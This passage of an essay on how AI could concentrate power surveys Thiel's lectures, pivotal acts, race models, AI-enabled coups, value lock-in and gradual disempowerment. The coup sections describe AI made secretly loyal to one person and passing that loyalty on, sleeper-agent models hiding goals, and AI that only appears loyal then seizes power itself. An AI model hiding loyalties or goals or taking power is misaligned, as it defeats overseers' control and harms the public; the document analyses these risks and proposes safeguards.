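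Thiel took the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026. Tuddenham (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel accused both men of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. By then he was also at odds with the heads of some leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for pacing in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Critics, however, suspect such companies of wanting rules that suit themselves.

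Many replies to Thiel concern his business interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. Palantir's government contracts depend on light oversight, and Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere but complains that it closes the debate, because nobody can discuss a rule's merits with people who believe that whoever wrote it serves the Antichrist. But he overstates how much of this is in Thiel's latest essay. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe and published in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

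Other critics point to surveillance. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* argues that Thiel, whose company helps the American government watch people, fits his own checklist for the Antichrist, including its obsession with apocalypse and control. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, repeated the charge after the Nashville lectures. Thiel has partly conceded it. In transcripts that The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* published, he said that companies like PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives and "get partially co-opted". The admission is significant because he holds that people who warn about AI serve a future tyrant whatever they intend, and the same standard applies to people who build surveillance software.

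None of this, including his stake in surveillance, refutes his claim that frightened people hand over power. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during the great emergencies of the twentieth century and only partly shrank back afterwards.

But a danger can be real even if it could serve as a pretext. *Voyages to the End of the World*, an earlier essay by Thiel and Wolfe in First Things, uses the comic *Watchmen* as an illustration. In the comic, a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions and frightens the superpowers into forming a world government. Exposing the hoax would remove the case for that government, whereas the atomic bomb was real and would have remained a danger whatever anyone's motives were. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the new technologies are dangerous, but he thinks stopping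 them would be more dangerous, because a society without growth turns nasty and drifts towards totalitarian rule. His case therefore depends on which risk is greater, and the history of pretexts cannot settle that.

The nuclear example also counts against his forecast. Fear of nuclear war was intense for decades but did not produce a world government. States guarded their independence, and several built large secret establishments at home. If fear of AI works the same way, the people best placed to exploit it are national leaders who already have police and armies, and they can cite the fear of losing to a foreign rival as easily as the fear of extinction. This is a good reason to demand that emergency powers over AI be narrow and expire on a fixed date, but not a reason for researchers to keep quiet about a danger they believe in.

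### Supremacy as a threat to rivals

Anyone who hopes to rule through supremacy must first gain it while rivals can still respond. Some of the sharpest criticism of such attempts comes from people who work on AI safety and take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces the wish for control to what he calls deep atheism, a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence itself. People who don't trust evolution, markets or intelligent machines to preserve what matters will want to take charge themselves, or to put someone who shares their values in charge. Carlsmith reads Alexander's Gardener this way, and thinks Alexander ends up accepting much of the risk of a Stalin.

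Carlsmith finds the same readiness in Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", in which someone uses AI to take one drastic step that stops everyone else from building a world-destroying AI. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He adds that he does not advocate this and means it only as a rough measure of the power required. Carlsmith asks what else people with that much power could do.

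Carlsmith then describes a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, in which an agent consists of a set of values and some amount of power, and nearly every capable agent seeks more power. A dangerous AI is then bad because it has the wrong values, since its wish to rule the universe is common among capable agents. People who accept this picture cannot condemn the AI for seeking power as such, because they want power for their own side too. To everyone else, they look like one more group competing for power. He thinks history gives people good reason to be suspicious of anyone who seeks great power, including those who promise to do good with it.

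He does not conclude that all control is wrong. He distinguishes between accepting power that comes legitimately and actively trying to become a dictator. He also thinks the law should forbid people from building bioweapons in their basements, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, society should follow it. He leaves open which risks of tyranny are worth taking.

In a 2022 post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch addressed colleagues who thought that a careful laboratory should plan to use its AI to shut down all other projects by force, for instance by hacking competitors or destroying their hardware. He argued that such a plan would do harm long before the laboratory had an AI able to carry it out. Other institutions would not want to cooperate with people who regarded them as targets, and staff would start to distrust new colleagues who might not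 support the plan. If the laboratory did obtain a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves, and that haste could cause the disaster they meant to prevent.

Critch accepted that somebody may have to stop dangerous projects, but he thought an AI developer acting on its own should not be the one to do it. In a second post that year, he proposed "pivotal processes", in which many people and institutions bring about the change together.

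The race model of Abraham and colleagues helps show how a bid for supremacy affects rivals. In the earlier example, first place was worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that accelerated alone gained a quarter of the difference, or 20. If the expected loss from disaster is 25, both countries can hold back. But if one announces that it will use victory to shut down its rival's AI programme permanently, and this lowers the value of second place to −20, the rival's gain from accelerating rises to 30. That exceeds the expected loss, so holding back is no longer in the rival's interest, even though the danger from AI is unchanged.

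Rivals have behaved in roughly this way before. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up work on the Soviet bomb. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 rather than wait to see what Iraq would do with it. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, so states do not always strike when a rival nears a decisive weapon.

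Yudkowsky made the case for acting anyway in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected five more developers to become able to destroy the world about two years after the first, and thought somebody would have to prevent this while the number was still small. If the others are already racing as fast as they can, a plan to stop them cannot make them go faster. This is a serious reply for anyone who is sure the race is already at full speed and governments will not act in time. Someone less sure has to weigh the damage the plan does to any chance of agreement, and that damage starts as soon as rivals suspect the plan exists. Keeping the plan secret delays their reaction but also prevents outsiders from checking what the planners intend to do with their power.

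A leader could instead try to make second place more attractive by promising to share the benefits of AI and leave its rivals independent. In the example, if the value of second place rises from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating falls to 10. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, and its rivals know this. They would have more reason to believe the promise if they could inspect the leader's work and could still retaliate, which requires the leader to stop short of supremacy.

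## How central control of AI could become permanent

A bad central authority would be less dangerous if people could count on outliving it. Most of the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century fell or softened within a few decades, which makes premise 4 seem less risky. How reassuring that record is depends on what ended those regimes and whether AI could prevent the same things from ending a future one.

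In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how totalitarian regimes ended. He describes them as trying to remake human nature and therefore to control almost every part of life. Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer than they did. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the leaders who won the succession struggles relaxed the system. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that these regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He admits there are few cases to learn from, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet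 bloc as roughly one.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A dictator depends on other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Commanders of elite units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this check in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. A leader with such systems could stage a coup without human supporters. Strikes might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could eventually replace any allies who had helped.

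One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers during an international crisis. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

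An AI's loyalty could also be hidden. If the head of an AI company had replaced its engineers with obedient AI, he could tell that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on until it reached systems the army used. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues consider today's deception basic and easy to discover. They expect detection methods to improve too, but auditors might still miss a hidden loyalty if the company had much better AI than they did.

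A small group might not need loyal AI throughout the army if nobody else could use the most capable systems. Executives or officials could restrict access on security grounds while keeping their own. They could then use the systems to hack the state's military robots, or to build weapons in factories with no human workers to raise the alarm. Davidson and colleagues combine all three dangers in a fictional scenario. The head of an American government project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Eventually he orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

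A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would depend on AI remaining obedient instead. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a coup might succeed with AI that only appeared loyal, and that the AI might then seize power itself. AI therefore frees a ruler from the risk of disobedience only if the ruler can control it reliably.

### Hidden dissent

People who hate a government often hide it, so none of them knows how many others agree. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can then depend on a few individuals. Suppose 100 people want a government gone. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If the police arrest the one who would have started, nobody protests, although the other 99 hate the government as much as before. In Romania in December 1989, people in a crowd began to jeer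 the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally he had called, and soldiers executed him four days later.

AI could help the police find the person who would start a revolt by examining far more messages and camera footage than human officers could. Caplan doubted that better surveillance of the public would prolong totalitarian rule, because the Soviet government after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the greater threat to such rule came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, who might one day lead it. He suggested that brain scans or genetic tests could eventually expose them. AI that analysed years of an official's messages and decisions might do something similar sooner.

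Any test of officials' loyalty would make mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 officials are sceptics and the test judges 90 per cent of people correctly, it will catch 9 sceptics and wrongly accuse 99 loyal officials. A ruthless leader could dismiss all 108, but the government would lose many capable people.

*A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) models how repression can lead to disaster. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore values loyalty more than competence in his advisers, which makes terrible decisions more likely. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. An AI adviser might be both loyal and expert, so the dictator wouldn't have to choose between the two. But he could still ignore its advice, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that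 Hitler was about to invade.

### The ruler's death

Many dictators leave the succession unclear because an obvious heir could become a rival. The historian Bret Devereaux makes this point in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026*, where he contrasts personal regimes with institutional ones. In an institutional regime, power belongs to the office, so the officeholder's death changes much less.

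A comment in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that successors also tend to be milder because dictators eliminate anyone ruthless enough to challenge them, so nobody equally brutal is left when they die. North Korea may be an exception because its rulers could choose and train heirs within the family. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse of 1991 if it had considered only hardliners in 1985 instead of choosing Gorbachev. He also thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

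AI might let a regime outlast its founder without any advance in medicine. The founder could give an AI a set of values and the power to enforce them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that this could lead to value lock-in, because AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to run institutions that competently pursue them for millions or perhaps trillions of years.

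The founder's values would first have to survive as information. Digital records can last because computers can compare copies and repair the damaged ones. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error between checks, and the errors are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance that the vote picks a wrong version is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. Storing copies in distant places would also protect the record against local disasters.

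An institution can't make its rules permanent just by preserving their wording, because later generations can reinterpret them. Judges have changed how they apply clauses of the US Constitution whose wording hasn't changed in two centuries. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares a constitution enforced by AGI to one whose judges could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and treat their answers as final. A preserved digital mind could give those answers. If the AI in charge drifted from its original values, the institution could compare it with a stored copy and restore it.

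Central control of AI could entrench a constitution that its writers sincerely believed was good. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the abolition of slavery and votes for women both required changes in existing power structures. They suggest that such advances might never have happened if earlier rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement. If people had built powerful AI in the 1960s, they might have given it the prejudices of the time without seeing anything wrong with them.

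The technical case is still at an early stage. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is more thorough, but it describes what would be possible rather than what is likely. It assumes that designers could give AI exactly the values they intended. Its estimate that lock-in could last millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

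### Foreign rivals

Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries was probably the main reason new leaders moderated totalitarian regimes. Senior officials were especially likely to see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it learns little from the rest of the world. Eventually it may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk.

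A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it, and its officials would have no better society to compare with their own. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits that the figures involve guesswork, but they show how much he relies on foreign rivals as a safeguard.

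In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom also suggested that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan found it highly implausible that, with modern communications, any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this.

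So far competitors have caught up quickly, as Caplan expected, and the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about an Anthropic model that can help with cyberattacks, predicts that comparable abilities will reach other laboratories and eventually open models. It adds that this would let smaller groups disrupt a country at a critical moment, which could make some kinds of coup easier. Even a lead of months might be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues warn that whoever staged a successful coup in the leading AI country could then gain control over the rest of the world.

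AI could also reduce the disadvantages of isolation. If AI could do most scientific research, a closed country might keep inventing without foreign ideas, and its leaders would no longer have to expose officials to life abroad to keep up with other countries.

### How the yearly odds add up

A regime can last for a very long time without being invulnerable. If its chance of falling is the same every year, h, then its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ.

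| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

The middle row shows why it matters whether AI removes every cause of collapse or only most of them. Suppose disobedient soldiers, hidden dissent, the ruler's death and foreign rivals each give a regime a 0.5 per cent chance of falling every year, or about 2 per cent together. If AI removes three of them, the regime will probably last a century, but the fourth will almost certainly end it within a thousand years.

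Nobody knows the yearly chance that a regime relying on AI will lose power, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than the average estimate would suggest. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A regime with the average rate, 1.05 per cent, would have about 3 chances in 100,000 of lasting a thousand years. But the correct answer is the average of the two survival chances, which is about 18 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the 0.1 per cent case.

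The rate could also change. A regime might become safer as it learned from failed revolts, or weaker as its problems accumulated. The formula cannot show which is more likely, and no country has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI.

### Safeguards before a takeover

If a regime could become this durable, safeguards would have to work before anyone seized power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or insert hidden loyalties into other AI. They also argue that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should use AI from several independent suppliers so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not spread through every system.

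They also want independent auditors to examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and they want security measures that bind even a company's most senior executives. To prevent exclusive access, companies should share powerful capabilities with other bodies, including auditors and legislatures, and keep records of how people use them. Governments should avoid merging AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

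A rule that AI must obey the law would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse an illegal order. But in a constitutional crisis the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI would have to obey one of them. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how AI should handle such cases. They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to a coup.

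They still expect the safeguards to help. Many people who would take power if it were easy might not try if it were hard. Leaders who don't know which of them will have the chance to seize power also have reason to agree on limits now. A government cannot rewrite its contracts with AI suppliers on its own, although one that controls the legislature could change the law that governs them.

### AI systems that governments already use

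Governments can weaken the checks on their power without advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in democratic and authoritarian states, using official documents, audits and investigative reports.

| System | Purpose | What the comparison reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Cameras that read vehicle number plates | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
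| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion and regulation is patchy |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly |
| Lavender, Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Identifying supposed security threats | Officials combined medical, location and other data on Uyghurs |
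| Sfera, Moscow | Paying for the metro by facial recognition | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests |

Sania and colleagues found the features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between kinds of government. Some official safeguards did little in practice. The Israeli military says that analysts verify whether Lavender's targets meet legal criteria, but according to investigative reports they checked only whether the target was male. In Moscow, past protesters reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. This resembles the arrest of the first protester in Granovetter's model.

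The Chinese and Russian systems were the most centralized, and few institutions could restrain them. But Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems carry authoritarian risks too. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the customers who own the data include businesses and homeowners' associations. Responsibility is spread so widely that it is hard to say who should answer for abuse. Informal data sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws, and no single decision could shut the network down. Dividing control among many users therefore protects people only if someone can hold those users to account.

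The comparison cannot establish whether fragmented systems are as dangerous as centralized ones. It covers only six systems, which differ greatly in scale and purpose, and Sania and colleagues left the study of features that might prevent abuse to later research. Their cases also include a successful correction, in which Amsterdam shut down SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. City officials cited test results showing that it performed worse than the existing process.

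### What a claim of permanence has to show

Amsterdam's decision illustrates why concentrated power need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that it leads to either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They distinguish the influence people have now from their chance of regaining it, because a population with almost no influence today could still have a realistic way to recover it. Even a long failure to recover influence would not prove that recovery was impossible.

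Suppose that one company has the best AI in the world and its shareholders cannot dismiss its founder. A court could still break the company up, its engineers could leave, and a foreign competitor might be six months behind. Anyone claiming that the founder's power was permanent would have to explain why the government could not enforce a breakup, why the company no longer needed its engineers, why the competitor could never catch up, and why none of this could later change. *AGI and Lock-in* addresses part of this by describing how an institution could preserve its values and defend itself, but it assumes that most of the world's powers already support the institution.

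It is reasonable to ask anyone who says that a concentration of power will last forever to show that every means of correcting it has failed. But this standard is too strict as a test of whether to act, because by the time it was met, it would be too late to correct anything. A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year would not meet the standard either, yet most people born under it would live under it all their lives.

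## Whether competition itself ends in concentrated power

Caplan relied on freer countries abroad to undermine a bad regime, which works only if those countries can keep up. Critics who would leave AI competition alone similarly assume that rivals will keep up with the leader, since competition stops dividing power once somebody wins. Large developers may have lower costs than small ones, AI may speed up the research that improves it, small differences in growth may compound, and winners may buy or disarm the losers. If these forces are strong enough, whoever wins may become a central authority even if people refuse to set one up.

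### Economies of scale

Training a leading AI model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If two companies each spend $10 billion on training, one with 500 million customers has to recover $20 from each, while one with 50 million has to recover $200. The larger company can charge less or put the difference into its next model. Its advantage is smaller in practice because each customer also adds to the cost of running the model.

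Customers also provide data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed-model companies could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Developers of open-weight models see little of what people do with downloaded copies.

Computing power is already very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. The capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a company that kept buying the same amount would see its share of new capacity halve in that time.

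So far, any advantage larger companies get from scale has been too small to shut out smaller competitors. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) found that Moonshot, which is based in China, the country with the 10 per cent, charged half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for a model that scored almost as well. Moonshot may be accepting thin margins to win customers, so its price is weak evidence about its costs, but it was still able to compete.

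### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months can matter far more when AI improves faster. Suppose one laboratory is three months behind another on the same path, and the capability of their AI doubles every year. The leader's AI is then about 19 per cent more capable. If AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable. The follower will reach the leader's current level three months later, unless the leader uses that time to stop it.

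The lead could also grow. A laboratory that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would have fewer employees who could leak its methods or take them to a competitor. It might also stop selling its best models, which would leave outsiders with less to copy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, suggests that the process may already have begun, because AI agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of them saw at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. That would slow progress in robots and weapons more than in software, so a laboratory might gain a large lead in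 AI well before it could turn that lead into physical power.

### Growth that compounds

Unequal growth could concentrate power without anyone attacking anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, describes a scenario in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. Each year the American economy would become 2.5 times as large and the Chinese economy twice as large, so the ratio between them would rise by a factor of 1.25. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about 9.3 times as large as the Chinese economy after ten years (1.25¹⁰).

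| Year | Growing 150% a year | Growing 100% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 98 | 32 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 1,024 | 9.3 |

After ten years the slower country is a thousand times richer than it was, but its share of their combined output has fallen from a half to about a tenth. Shares shift much more slowly at ordinary growth rates. A country that grows by 3 per cent a year gains only about 10 per cent in a decade on one that grows by 2 per cent. If the two started with equal output, the faster one would need roughly 230 years to produce nine times as much as the other.

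The example assumes that the difference in growth rates lasts. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason why it might increase. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. The post models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Let k be 0.01, and let one economy start at 2 and another at 1, so they initially grow at 2 and 1 per cent a year. The larger is twice the size of the smaller at the start, six times in year 40 and 26 times in year 48. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate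 growth very much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely among themselves, it would need more than half before it could outgrow them. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output would take the United States from 25 per cent of world output to a little over 70. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

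Countries also depend on each other for goods such as advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Cutting off trade might therefore reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a time. Forethought thinks a government might accept this if its economy could recover within weeks, or might separate from its trading partners gradually.

Forethought finds one objection most convincing to the idea that a single country could outgrow the rest of the world, which is that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can take apart its products, steal its designs or train their own AI on its AI's answers. Much of the world's machinery is also outside the leading country. If an American AI showed workers in a German factory how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. American companies would compete fiercely for such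 contracts, so competition inside the leading country would spread its technology to others. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if its government made a concerted effort to stop this spread. A group that had already taken over the country would find that easier than a democracy would, in which case power would become concentrated at home first and abroad afterwards. An alliance that wanted to exclude authoritarian states might also manage it by extending the present export controls on chips.

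Members of such an alliance would have some reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this risk would deter an alliance with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and nobody owns the rest. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim at least 90 per cent of the energy available in space, and would keep that share even after its rivals caught up in technology.

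### Buying or disarming the losers

In 1872 Standard Oil bought most of the other refineries in Cleveland within a few months, and by about 1880 it controlled roughly 90 per cent of American oil refining. A leading AI company might similarly use a temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for rules that hinder its competitors, or sabotage their work.

Forethought asks whether such a company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, meaning machinery and buildings, while it was the only company with the best AI, and kept that monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought first expected physical capital to take about a year to double once AGI arrived. It later found faster doubling more plausible,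 but still considers the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to step in.

Governments have broken up dominant companies before, but no court can break up a country that has disarmed its rivals. Even the breakup of Standard Oil, which the US Supreme Court ordered in 1911, came after the company had dominated its industry for about thirty years.

### The first project as a world government

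Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) describes how competition could end in concentrated power without anyone planning it. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey. The obvious answer is the project's governing board, which would then control that AI and every later system it helped to build. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. That would make the board a de facto world government, which could give power back, for instance by publishing the project's models, but only if it chose to.

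Whether competition ends in concentrated power depends on how fast, how large and how concentrated the intelligence explosion is. One project would have to become overwhelmingly powerful before its rivals catch up, so its AI would have to improve quickly and keep improving long enough that rivals couldn't match its lead. It would also need to do this with little outside help. Suppliers can't slow down a project that improves its AI through better software on chips it already owns, but a project that needs new chips depends on companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, and on the governments that can give those companies orders.

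Even if all three conditions hold, others could intervene. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, because its own government can watch it and has far more force. No government stands above a national project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until the project shared its models. A group of governments would be harder to stop, since it would have more force, might include every important chip supplier and would leave fewer opponents. Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies over a single government, because the members could restrain one another.

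Forethought calls the note work in progress and holds its conclusions weakly. It does not estimate how likely the scenario is, but it thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely and finds no evidence that rules out a very fast and concentrated one. The scenario also assumes that the project can make its AI obey.

### What a race does to the winner's own country

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence before China does. They grant its assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But they argue that a state would have to overcome three dangers to win the race. Its rivals might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of the AI, and its own political system might not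 survive the victory.

They think slow growth is unlikely to lead to military dominance. Losing states would see the result coming and could use spies or force long before the leader became too strong to challenge, and the technology would spread across borders in the meantime. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its economic argument, so the two works do not contradict each other, but the growth example is much less reassuring for the leading country if its rivals can fight back.

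A rapid advance is no safer. If foreign spies can steal the project's work, rivals keep pace and the race achieves little. Security strong enough to stop the spies gives rivals more reason to attack. The leader might avoid an attack if its rivals believed they could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

Suppose the United States wins anyway and the AI obeys its controllers, who might be a company, a project director or part of the security services. The same superiority that lets them defeat foreign armies also gives them power over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup much more likely to succeed, and that democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A race makes safeguards harder to design because the project has to work quickly and in secret.

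One of their examples shows why a government might race despite the danger. The government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. If there is also a 15 per cent chance that whoever controls a successful project takes over the country, the chance of avoiding both loss of control and a takeover is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, which is worse than the 80 per cent from holding back. But this calculation treats a takeover as a loss, and the officials making the decision may expect to be the ones in control.

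*The Manhattan Trap* describes power concentrating through a national project, which is already a form of centralized control. The paper is therefore poor evidence that ordinary competition among many companies must end with a single ruler. It offers stronger support for the view that a race between states is not a pluralist alternative to central authority, since the race gives each state a reason to centralize. Katzke and Futerman recommend that states agree to hold back and verify each other's compliance.

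Rendall and colleagues give concentrated power less attention, focusing on the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They do warn that a state with superintelligence could turn relations between independent states into a hierarchy, and that an uncontrolled AI might put itself at the top. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants America to win partly because he fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

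Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were obviously under way. If rivals do hesitate, war becomes less likely, but the leader has a better chance of being the only one to build superintelligence. Over a longer period, they expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A winner would then have to control computers everywhere to keep its monopoly.

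### Losing influence without a ruler

Competition could also leave people powerless even if nobody wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this danger among catastrophic risks, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how it might happen. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and about 70 per cent of output is consumer spending. Companies have to attract workers and please customers, and most customers have money because they work.

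If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff or close human supervision lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does the influence of people who live on them. Strikes and boycotts lose their force. Suppose people direct nearly all spending at first, and then total output grows tenfold while their incomes only double. They are richer than before, but they now direct only about a fifth of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

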